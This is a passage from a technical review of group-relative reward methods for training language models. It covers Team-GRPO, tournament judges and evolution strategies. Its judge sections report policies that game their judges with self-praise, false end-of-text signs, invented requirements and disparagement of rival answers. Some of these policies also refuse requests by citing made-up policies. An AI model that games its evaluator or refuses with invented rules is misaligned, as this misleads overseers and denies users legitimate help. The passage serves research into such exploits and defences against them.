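### Crediting an answer with what it adds

Gao and colleagues propose a correction called Team-GRPO. Let R be the total reward of the group, and let R′ be the total that the other K − 1 answers would earn if they were the whole group. The advantage is

R − K/(K − 1) × R′

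This is K times the change the answer makes to the group's mean reward. R′ does not depend on the answer, so its expected contribution is zero, and R supplies both the answer's own value and its externality with α = +1. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this kind of credit a difference reward.

Suppose a group has three copies of answer A and one B, and each answer's reward is the fraction of its groupmates that differ from it. Each A earns 1/3 and B earns 1, so the mean is 0.5. Without B the mean would be 0, and multiplying the difference by the group size gives B an advantage of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Without one of the As the mean would be 2/3, so each A has an advantage of −0.67. GRPO's advantages are +0.5 for B and −0.17 for each A, which have the same signs but are a quarter of the size. A factor of 4/3 in this reduction comes from GRPO's shorter step and applies equally to quality. The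 remaining factor of three reduces the diversity bonus's weight relative to quality.

When rewards come from pairwise distances, the trainer can calculate R′ from distances it already has. If a judge has to rate the whole set, Team-GRPO needs K more judgements per group. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves only one, and diversity isn't defined for a single answer, so the trainer estimates the baseline from that answer and the rest of the batch.

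The correction also makes updates noisier. In one exact calculation with matched step sizes, its variance was 5.3 times that of subtracting the others' mean for groups of three, and 1.1 to 2.1 times for the larger groups tested. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias, which was 39% to 86% of the true gradient in the same calculation. GRPO could still be the better choice for small batches in which the externality hardly matters.

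Two other methods estimate the same gradient for particular rewards. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits each answer with the diversity that the group would lose without it. Orney and colleagues score many smaller sets drawn from the group and credit each answer with the average score of the sets that contain it. Their method needs more answers than the set size, so it cannot score pairs when the group has only two answers.

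### Matching the answers to a survey

The identity also predicts where training ends. Let t(y) be the target share of answer y, and let its reward be 2t(y) minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. The group's mean reward is then highest when the policy matches the target. Apart from a constant, the update follows

2t(y) − (1 + α)π(y)

and it stops when this quantity is equal for all answers that still occur. With α = +1, that happens at the target. With α = 0, the differences between the answers' shares become twice as large as in the target, until the rarest answers disappear. A repeated answer costs both itself and its groupmate some reward, and REINFORCE counts only the first loss. With GRPO and two answers, π(y) drops out altogether and the most popular answer takes everything. The table gives the predicted shares for one target.

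| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and Team-GRPO | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| REINFORCE | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues tested such predictions with GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of international survey questions. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and used that country's real distribution of answers as the target. Training ran for 200 steps with 256 answers per step, regardless of group size. They then sampled 32 answers to each of 1,154 test items, which came from 510 questions not used in training. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the model's and the country's shares for each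 answer option. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Groups of two | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Poly-EPO, scoring pairs | not possible | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO more than doubled the error, as the team had predicted before the run. After training, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed on 97% of the test items, up from 17% before training. Larger groups prevented total collapse but left the error more than twice that of Team-GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help. Across 13 configurations, the predicted share of the most common answer correlated with the measured share at 0.995.

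The reward in this experiment was an unbiased estimate of the test measure, apart from a constant. GRPO therefore failed because of its update, not because the reward was badly chosen.

### Open-ended answers

For open-ended requests, Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with a reward of quality times (1 + 2 × average distance from the groupmates). Each run had 150 steps of 64 answers. They tested three runs per method and group size on 400 NoveltyBench prompts, with ten answers to each. The benchmark counts distinct answers and also measures utility, the sum of the new answers' quality, with less weight on later ones because a user may stop asking.

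| | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced the best single answers but the least varied sets of answers. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

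Raising the diversity coefficient λ made GRPO's answers less diverse. In groups of two, as λ rose from 0.25 to 2, the average distance between answers late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.147 for GRPO but increased from 0.166 to 0.249 for Team-GRPO. GRPO's result fits the example with qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, in which a larger λ widens the stronger answer's lead most when the answers differ.

The reward model and the benchmark's scorer came from the same family, which could have favoured answers that suit both, so the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 regroup and rescore the answers to 100 prompts. For groups of two, it counted 4.09 distinct answers before training, 2.27 after GRPO and 4.36 after Team-GRPO.

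DARLING's own results look better for GRPO. With eight answers per prompt, Li and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B from 5.28 to 5.49 distinct answers while improving quality. Their model, reward and training data were all different, but the identity makes the result plausible, because groups of eight keep much of the diversity bonus. Gao and colleagues calculate that when the reward multiplies quality by a yes-or-no measure of difference, GRPO with groups of eight reaches 93% of Team-GRPO's group reward.

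### When a larger bonus is enough

If GRPO keeps only a fraction of the bonus, multiplying the bonus by the inverse of that fraction should correct for the loss. For groups of K, the multiplier is 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. The correction is exact when both members of a pair receive the same bonus. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on a task with four options of unequal quality and a bonus for variety. With groups of four, GRPO put 88% of the probability on the best option. Tripling the bonus lowered this to 54%, close to Team-GRPO's 53%. With groups of two, GRPO chose the best option every time, even with five times the bonus.

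Some methods already include such a correction. The reward that Arabi and colleagues use for matching distributions penalizes repeated answers twice as heavily as the reward in the survey experiment. They train with groups of 64, for which the required multiplier is 2.03, so doubling is almost exactly right. They prove that subtracting the group mean leaves a push towards fewer distinct answers with a weight of only 1/K. In their experiments, training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on survey questions and on draws from an urn. When Gao and colleagues tried the same reward on their survey task, the error was 0.096 with groups of four and 0.073 with groups of eight. With groups of two, this reward produces the same advantages as GRPO.

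Fu and colleagues avoid the multiplier by standardizing the diversity bonus separately before adding it to the advantage. They show that an answer's average distance from the others in its group then gives the same credit as the change in diversity when that answer is left out. In a group of two, the answers still receive no diversity credit, because their average distances are equal.

When the reward is the product of quality and diversity, no multiplier is exact in general. The better answer in a pair gets a larger reward for the same distance, so part of the reward only shifts points from one answer to the other. This part does not change the group's total, so it is absent from the true gradient, but GRPO includes it. With graded qualities and distances, the best multiplier that Gao and colleagues found recovered 11% of the optimal group reward in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and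 96% in groups of eight. Their search for the best coefficient on NoveltyBench covered only groups of two, so a larger bonus might close much of the gap in the table above with groups of eight.

Larger groups do not always help. On Poly-EPO's reward, which multiplies correctness by the number of strategies, GRPO achieved 67% of Team-GRPO's result in groups of two but only 44% in groups of eight, because GRPO settled on a single correct strategy.

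GRPO does as well as Team-GRPO when the best policy for the group is also the best for outscoring groupmates. One example is a pass@K reward that divides one point equally among the correct answers, so the group's total is 1 if any answer is right. In a group of two, a lone correct answer scores 1 point more than the wrong one, and two correct answers tie at half a point each. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards produce the same differences, so GRPO trains accuracy here. A policy that always answers correctly is optimal under both objectives.

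The two objectives can still lead to different policies if the model cannot master every problem. If it solves a problem with probability p, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², whose derivative is 2(1 − p). The gradient of pass@2 therefore gives more weight to gains in p on problems the model rarely solves, while GRPO with this reward weights equal gains in p equally on all problems.

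## Answers ranked against each other by a judge

No program can check a research report or a travel plan, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge can score each answer separately, or compare the answers in a group and reward the winners. Comparing makes each answer's reward depend on the others, even if the developer only wants good answers and doesn't care whether they are diverse.

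Scoring each answer separately has two weaknesses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArenaRL* that a policy's answers become more alike as it improves, so a judge may score nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In one group they examined, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. GRPO magnifies these random differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The second weakness is that the same score may stand for different levels of quality on different questions or at different stages of training, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament-GRPO*. A policy may also reach full marks on easy criteria such as style, which then no longer separate its answers.

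### From comparisons to advantages

ArenaRL trains agents that search for information, call tools and then write an answer. The policy makes a group of attempts at each request. A language-model judge scores the attempts two at a time against a rubric, including their reasoning and tool calls. Such judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the judge scores each pair in both orders and the trainer adds each attempt's two scores.

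Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues tried five tournament formats. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each one, using groups of eight answers, and measured how often its travel plans beat reference plans from stronger models. Before this training, the model's plans won 16.4% of the time.

| Format | Who meets whom | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
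|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | Knockout, with a draw based on a first ranking | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Random draw, out after two defeats | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records, for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |

In a knockout with a random draw, the two best attempts can meet in the first round, and one of them finishes too low. Seeding reduces this risk. The policy makes one attempt without random sampling, the judge compares every other attempt with it, and the scores give an initial ranking. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. An attempt's final rank depends on the round it reaches, with average scores from its matches breaking ties. Zhang and colleagues chose this format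 because it came close to the round robin with half the comparisons.

The trainer gives the best attempt a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the rest evenly spaced values, then standardizes these rewards. In a group of eight, the advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 for the top half and the negatives of these for the bottom half. Because ranks ignore how much better one attempt is than another, they magnify small differences, just as dividing by the standard deviation does. Ranking helps only if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its separate scores.

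Tournament-GRPO scores answers through repeated knockout tournaments. The trainer shuffles eight answers and splits them into pairs or groups of four. The judge picks one winner from each pair, or two from each group of four, and every winner gets a point and advances. After several tournaments, each with a new draw, the trainer rescales each answer's total points to between 0 and 1, adds a point for correct format and passes the result to GRPO.

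*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments on problems that a program can check. When all the solutions in a group are right or all are wrong, the checker's rewards produce no update, so a judge compares the reasoning instead. Mixed groups keep the checker's rewards. A version that needs fewer comparisons compares each new solution only with the best, worst and median of those already finished, which takes at most 18 comparisons for a group of eight. Because win rates would then depend on which solutions were compared, the trainer fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every solution a strength such that the difference between two strengths predicts the chance of winning.

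In one of the team's examples, the judge compared two wrong solutions to a problem whose answer was 27. It preferred the one that extrapolated a pattern from small cases and reached 20 over the one that guessed 41, partly because 20 was closer. The team regards this as useful credit for better reasoning, but the update also makes a wrong argument more likely.

### Gains over absolute scoring

All three methods beat the best absolute-scoring baseline in their own experiments. The table gives win rates against reference answers in the first two rows and benchmark scores in the others.

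| Method and task | Best absolute scoring | Best tournament |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL, travel plans | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| ArenaRL, research reports | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| ArenaRL, writing | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Tournament-GRPO, research reports | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| Tournament-GRPO, medical questions | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| Reasoning Arena, mathematics, science and code | 51.3 | 53.9 |

ArenaRL's large gains do not show the effect of comparison alone, because its judge saw the reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for the absolute baselines saw only the final answers. The two evaluators on travel and research tasks then considered the whole process, and one of them was the same model as ArenaRL's training judge. The win rates on research reports count only completed answers. The agent trained with ArenaRL completed 99% of its reports and the one trained with GRPO only 17%, so much of the practical gain came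 from completing more reports.

Yang and colleagues held the policy, data and judge fixed, which makes for a fairer comparison. They report that a tournament beat the strongest baseline by 4.52 points after two passes through the data, but that figure is its lead over a round robin. GDPO, which normalizes each rubric score separately, did slightly better than the round robin, so the tournament's lead over absolute scoring was 4.38 points. The winning tournament was also the best of ten configurations, each trained once. Four of the ten finished below GDPO, and the ten averaged only 1.1 points above it. Comparison alone gave no clear advantage over a good absolute method, although some tournament designs did. The first pass took 68 hours for a tournament with three repeats, compared with about 11 for separate scoring and 89 for the round robin.

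In Reasoning Arena, training with the checker alone gave an average score of 46.3. Adding a judge that scored solutions separately, only in groups where the checker gave every solution the same score, raised the average to 51.3. Replacing the judge's separate scores with a full round robin raised it to 53.5, and a tournament with fewer comparisons reached 53.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from using groups that would otherwise produce no update. The separate scores could only be 0, ½ or 1, so a finer scale might narrow the gap between separate scoring and comparisons. Holding tournaments in every group gave only 51.6, which suggests that the checker provides the better training signal in groups where its scores differ.

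### Win rates when quality has a single scale

Win rates in a round robin always average one half, however good the answers are. A rising reward therefore cannot show that a policy is improving, which is why Yang and colleagues relied on separate evaluations.

When a judge ranks answers against each other, the total reward for the group is fixed, and training cannot increase it. The group mean is therefore constant, and subtracting it does no harm. The competition comes from the reward itself, because one answer can gain only if another loses.

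Such a reward still works well if the judge follows a single scale of quality and the chance of winning rises with the difference in quality between two answers. A better answer then has a higher expected win rate than a worse one against any set of opponents, so training favours it. An answer also wins more often when its rivals fail, but a policy that writes its answers separately can only take advantage of this by writing better ones, as on mathematics problems.

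### Judges with cyclic preferences

A judge may have no single scale. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, that a judge rates in three categories. In each category one answer gets 0.9, another 0.6 and the last 0.3:

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | A | C | B |
| Category 2 | B | A | C |
| Category 3 | C | B | A |

If the judge prefers whichever answer is better in more categories, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, although all three have the same average. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because a reward model gives each answer a single number, which puts the answers in order.

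Suppose a policy writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and two copies of the same answer tie. The expected win rates are 45% for A, 65% for B and 40% for C, so training makes B more common. Once B is common, C wins most often, and once C is common, A does. The policy can keep changing without getting better, while the average win rate stays at 50%.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They split a reward based on pairs into a symmetric part, which both answers share, and an antisymmetric part, which one answer gains and the other loses. A win rate minus one half is purely antisymmetric. If an update follows the gradient of an objective, making answer A more common must affect the push towards answer B exactly as making B more common affects the push towards A. With an antisymmetric reward, these two effects have opposite signs. The update is therefore not the gradient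 of any objective, except in special cases, such as when each answer has a fixed value and every margin of victory is the difference between the two answers' values.

Training can still move towards a single answer when there is no objective. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, the margins are equal and do not fit that exception. But training still moves towards A, because A has the highest win rate whatever the policy's current mix of answers. If the preferences instead form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no such answer for training to move towards.

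Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found that leading judge models produced cycles in 5% to 9% of sets of four answers. They attribute most of these cycles to random error. If they are right, the cycles mainly add noise, since the judge's average preferences would still have a consistent order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that inconsistency generally increased as the compared models became closer in quality, and that a weaker judge was less consistent. Both findings also fit random error, but they suggest that inconsistency grows during training as a policy's answers converge.

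Liu, Zhang and their team removed the comparisons that conflicted with the best overall order before calculating rewards. Their method scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 52.0 for Elo ratings, 51.6 for win rates and 48.4 for separate scores. The first three differ by little more than their margins of error of about one point, so occasional cycles probably do little harm in practice. For cycles that reflect real preferences, *Back to Blackwell* (2026) proposes seeking a policy that does as well as possible against its worst-case opponent. In the example above, that policy would write A, B and C equally often.

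### How an answer can influence the reading of its rivals

When a judge reads two answers together, one may make the other look worse than it would alone. For example, an answer could include a warning that answers of another kind are unreliable, or a made-up requirement that only it meets. Candidates can therefore interact through the shared judge even though neither has access to the other's answer.

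Suppose a judge forms a numerical impression of each answer, and an answer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its impression minus its rival's. Suppose also that a passage disparaging the rival lowers the impression of the answer containing it by 0.5 and that of the rival by 1. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the passage raises its answer's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the judge scored that answer alone, the passage would lower its score.

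The incentive to include a disparaging passage stays the same as the group grows, because the passage is present in every comparison its answer enters. The answer wins 62% of its comparisons whether it has seven rivals or one. By contrast, when a learner harms one rival in a shared environment, the damage counts for less as the number of comparators grows. If every answer contains a disparaging passage, win rates return to 50% and all the answers are worse, but an answer that then omits the passage wins only 38% of the time.

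No study has measured whether training on comparisons makes answers disparage their rivals. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using each answer's win rate within its group as the reward. The trained model praised its own answers, inserted false signs that the text had ended, and added made-up requirements, which its own answer met, to the user's request. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, tended to treat these requirements as real when it judged the model on Arena-Hard. The small model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the scores of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

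The team notes that the invented requirements may have worked by making the judge mark the other answer down, but it did not measure how much of the model's success came from this and how much from making its own answer look better. With a judge that scores both answers, as ArenaRL's does, researchers could separate the two effects by removing the invented requirements from one answer and checking whether the other answer's score rises.

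Models can also learn self-praise and invented rules when their answers are scored separately. When the same team trained the model this way, it learned to refuse requests, cite a made-up policy that forbade them and declare its refusal correct. Separate scoring may also have taught the models in Tournament-GRPO to tailor their answers to the judge. After the first pass, GRPO with separate rubric scores ranked second of the six trained baselines under the training judge, but last under a judge from a newer model family. Both kinds of scoring reward flattery, but comparison also gives a model a reason to make its rival look worse.

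The evidence on length is weaker. Zhou and colleagues report that the model trained with their lower-compute tournament wrote long solutions, while the model that a judge had scored separately on every problem wrote much shorter ones. The tournament model was also more accurate, so its longer solutions may simply contain better reasoning.

### Safeguards

These methods variously show the judge each pair of answers in both orders or in random order. This counters a bias toward answers in a particular position, but not the effect of a misleading passage, which is present in either order.

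A reference answer gives the judge something to rely on besides the candidates' claims. Zhou and colleagues showed their judge the correct answer and used the checker to decide every mixed group, so a persuasive wrong solution could not outscore a right one in the same group. Research reports and travel plans rarely have such a reference answer.

Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks, and Yang and colleagues fixed five to seven criteria for each question before training. In principle, fixed criteria make it easier for a judge to reject an invented requirement. But Liu, Yu and their team found that rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting a judge that scored answers separately without reasoning first. The rubrics improved its agreement with a stronger judge, but the policies still learned to earn high scores that the stronger judge did not confirm. Explicitly warning the stronger judge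 about the refusal trick in its instructions also failed.

Checking results with a judge not used in training can expose some exploitation. Every tournament model that Yang and colleagues tested this way stayed ahead of the baselines. But such a check can miss tricks that work on many judges, as the success of invented requirements with GPT-4.1 shows. Human evaluation is a stronger test, and Zhang and colleagues found that people agreed with their evaluation judges 73.9% of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) instead aims to predict which known flaws in a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

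If the judge read each answer in a separate context, no answer could influence how the judge scored its rivals, even if the trainer then ranked the scores. But the scores would again bunch together and drift, which are the problems that led developers to use comparisons.

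## Ranking separately tested candidates in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test each candidate alone and then, in many versions, rank the scores. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced these optimization methods in the 1960s and 1970s. In the versions described here, the candidates are slightly altered copies of one set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The training population is therefore made up of different policies, whereas GRPO compares different answers from one policy.

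### One step of an evolution strategy

Let θ be the current parameters. A step goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws N random vectors ε, each with one normally distributed number per parameter.
2. It adds each vector, multiplied by a small number σ, to θ. This gives N candidates.
3. It tests each candidate alone and records the reward.
4. It turns the rewards into weights, which are higher for better candidates.
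5. It moves θ by the weighted average of the vectors:

θ ← θ + step size × (1/N) × Σ weight × ε

The trainer needs only the rewards, not their derivatives, so the method also works when the reward changes in jumps. If the weights are the raw rewards, the expected update follows the gradient of the average reward of a randomly perturbed copy. Here ε/σ has the same role as the score function in GRPO and also averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged.

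### Replacing rewards with ranks

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, discard the rewards once they have put the candidates in order. The kth best of N candidates gets the weight

max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln k) / S − 1/N

where S is the sum of the numerators for all N candidates. With ten candidates, the best gets +0.33, the second +0.16 and the third +0.07. The fourth gets almost nothing, the fifth −0.06 and each of the other five −0.10. The formula is closely related to the one in CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used method that also learns in which directions to make the perturbations larger. In the team's experience the exact formula matters little, as long as it uses ranks and never gives a worse candidate more weight.

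One reason for ranking is that any order-preserving change of the reward leaves the update unchanged. For example, a designer can replace a positive reward with its cube or its logarithm without affecting training. Standardized scores, however, stay the same only if the designer adds a constant to all rewards or multiplies them by a positive number.

The other reason to rank candidates is to limit the effect of outliers. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme rewards distort the gradient and can make the search unstable or end it too early. Suppose nine candidates score 1 to 9 and the tenth scores 1,000. After standardization, the tenth has +3.00 and the others all lie between −0.35 and −0.32, so the differences among them nearly vanish. Ranking gives each candidate the weight it would have had if the tenth had scored 10.

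### Quantiles as an objective

Ranks always have the same total, so it is not obvious what a rank-based method maximizes. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) answers this with quantiles. Each candidate x gets the value w(u(x)), where u(x) is the share of the current distribution of candidates that scores better than x, and w is a chosen function that never increases as u grows.

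Averaged over the current distribution, this value is always the average of w between 0 and 1, however good the candidates are. Ollivier and colleagues therefore hold the comparison fixed during each step. They look for a small change to the distribution that would score better against the quantiles of the old one, and recalculate the quantiles afterwards. In a sample of N candidates, one with j better rivals gets the weight

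w((j + ½)/N) / N

Measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution makes the ideal path independent of how the designer writes the parameters. A version of CMA-ES follows from the same construction.

The simplest choice of w is 1 for the best share q of candidates and 0 for the rest. Ollivier and colleagues prove that, in an ideal process with infinitely many candidates and infinitely small steps, the score needed to be in the top q never falls. If q is one half, for example, the median never gets worse. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) extends the proof to steps of finite size. With a finite population, chance can make this score fall. A large enough population follows the ideal path closely with high probability, but the theorem doesn't give the size required, which Ollivier and colleagues presume is larger than the populations used in practice.

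Genetic algorithms keep a set of candidates and produce new ones by copying, mutating and combining them. Many use truncation or tournament selection, the two copying rules that Jaderberg and colleagues tried. Truncation corresponds to the simple w above. A tournament can have more than two entrants, and larger tournaments favour top-ranked candidates more strongly. The algorithm only compares the entrants' scores from separate tests, so the entrants don't interact.

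### Why harming the others gains nothing

As with GRPO on mathematics problems, no candidate can affect another's reward, because the trainer draws the perturbations independently and tests each copy alone. With rivals' scores fixed, a candidate can gain weight only by scoring higher. Two candidates whose own rewards have the same distribution therefore have the same expected weight, even if one would sabotage rivals if tested alongside them.

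If the trainer tested each of the four learners in the earlier example separately, the harmful move couldn't hurt another learner. It would only lower the score of the learner that made it, dropping that learner from a four-way tie to last place.

### Selection for lucky candidates

However, a candidate's expected weight depends on the whole distribution of its reward, not only on the average. Suppose ten candidates always score 1.0. Another ten average only 0.8, but their scores vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 1, perhaps because they take risks. In a single test, each of these has a 0.42 probability of scoring above 1.0. The probability that all ten stay below 1.0 is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.004, so the best of the twenty comes from the worse group with probability about 0.996.

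If the trainer copies only that winner, it almost always copies a gambler. Over many rounds the population becomes riskier and its average reward falls from 0.9 towards 0.8. This happens even though no candidate has harmed another and the ranking has worked as designed. The ranking rewards a high quantile, and the gamblers have a higher one despite their lower average. A candidate needs a reward of 1.64 to be in the top fifth of a population made up only of gamblers, compared with 1.0 in a population of steady candidates.

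Adding more candidates doesn't help. Ollivier and colleagues treat the noise in each test as a hidden random seed that selection cannot influence. As the population grows, the update becomes predictable, but it still depends on how often each kind of candidate gets a lucky score. In a large population with equal numbers of both kinds, the top fifth would consist entirely of gamblers.

### Remedies

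The trainer can test each candidate several times and average the results, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of tests. It can also use the same random seed for every candidate, so that they all face the same starting positions or questions. If the seed shifts all ten noisy scores by the same amount, the worse group has one chance to score high by luck instead of ten.

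| How the trainer tests the twenty candidates | Chance that the best comes from the worse group |
|---|---|
| One test each | 99.6% |
| Average of 25 tests each | 82% |
| Average of 100 tests each | 21% |
| One test each, with fully shared noise | 42% |

Selecting a larger fraction reduces the gamblers' advantage without extra tests. With one independent test each, gamblers take on average 78% of the places in the best five but only 42% in the best ten. In large populations, truncation makes gamblers more common if the selected fraction is below 0.42, their chance of beating 1.0, and less common if it is above. Small tournaments have a similar effect. With equal numbers of both kinds, gamblers win 46% of tournaments between two candidates and 62% of those between four.

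But weak selection slows the search. Ollivier and colleagues report that selecting the better half is often not selective enough. On the standard test problem of minimizing the sum of the squared coordinates, the best fraction to select is about 0.27, or less if the population is larger than the number of dimensions. Selecting 0.27 would favour the gamblers after a single test. Averaging ten tests would be just enough to reverse this, since it lowers a gambler's chance of beating 1.0 to 0.26.

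Weights proportional to the reward avoid this bias because a candidate's expected weight then depends only on its average reward. However, they are more sensitive to outliers, which is the problem that ranking solves.

### Fine-tuning language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which brought evolution strategies to deep networks, used rank transformation among other common enhancements. The main language-model versions of 2025 and 2026 use standardized rewards instead. Their reward is usually the share of questions answered correctly, which cannot produce extreme outliers.

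Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use evolution strategies to train all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 perturbed copies per step and standardized the rewards within each step. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so a candidate could not score well through lucky sampling. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. GRPO with groups of 30 gained 21.4 points from the same number of evaluations, even though the team tuned GRPO's settings separately for each model and used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout.

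The researchers also rewarded a model for short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. This did not happen with the evolution strategy, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the evolution strategy searches for regions where many nearby parameter settings score well, while an exploit often works only at an isolated point.

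EGGROLL, the method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), uses simpler perturbations that graphics processors can handle in large batches. When fine-tuning language models, it gives all candidates the same questions, subtracts the population's mean score on each question and divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each question, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions, and EGGROLL avoids this. With equal hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. That model had a recurrent design that makes large populations efficient to run. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed similarly.

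Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned the settings of both methods for Qwen3-4B and found smaller gaps.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

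Training one model on the four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy moved its parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as training it with GRPO. The evolution strategy lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. Most of the extra movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and an evolution strategy using the same amount of computation and got a different result for single answers, with GRPO improving accuracy more on average. The evolution strategy did better on the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is correct. After training on school mathematics, GRPO scored below the untrained model on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both methods standardized their rewards, so relative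 scoring alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The effect of standardization depends on the size of the population. Ba and colleagues call it a key ingredient in their experiments, whose main comparison used 32 perturbations. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used only two. They scored each perturbation by the difference in reward between adding it to the model and subtracting it. As in GRPO with groups of two, standardization erased the size of the gap between the two scores, so a nearly meaningless difference moved the model as far as a large one. Ranking the two scores would have the same effect. With standardization, accuracy collapsed towards zero for all three model sizes on both tasks. With raw differences, it never collapsed, and it improved in five of the six cases.

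EGGROLL also tests each perturbation in both directions. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) replaced this with a leave-one-out estimate that needs only one test per perturbation. Given equal time, the new version was significantly better in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### When candidates are tested together

Separate testing makes these methods harmless, whether they use ranks or standardized rewards. Sarkar and colleagues propose using EGGROLL to train language models that interact with other agents. If each candidate meets only fixed partners from outside the population, it still cannot affect its rivals' scores. It may harm a partner, but only if doing so raises its own reward.

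Ranking is no longer harmless when the trainer puts several members of the population into the same episode, where one can lower another's reward. Nominally separate tests could also interact if they had a time limit and shared a processor, because a candidate that used most of the processor's time could make the others fail. The same problem arises when poultry breeders select among hens that share a cage, and when the networks in population-based training learn in a common environment.

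## Firms, hens and quail selected within small groups

Decades before GRPO existed, biologists and economists worked out what happens when rivals affect one another's scores. Animal breeders have tested the theory on birds.

### Schaffer's condition

Evolutionary game theory asks whether a strategy can resist invasion. Almost everyone in a population uses the same strategy, one member (the mutant) tries another, and the rest copy the mutant if it does better than they do. In a very large population whose members meet at random, one mutant hardly changes the average payoff of the others, so its strategy spreads only if its own payoff is higher. M. E. Schaffer pointed out in 1988 that a small population is different, because a mutant that harms the others lowers the average it has to beat. In Schaffer's version, a strategy resists invasion by the N − 1 others' standard if, for every possible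 mutant,

mutant's payoff ≤ average payoff of the other N − 1 members

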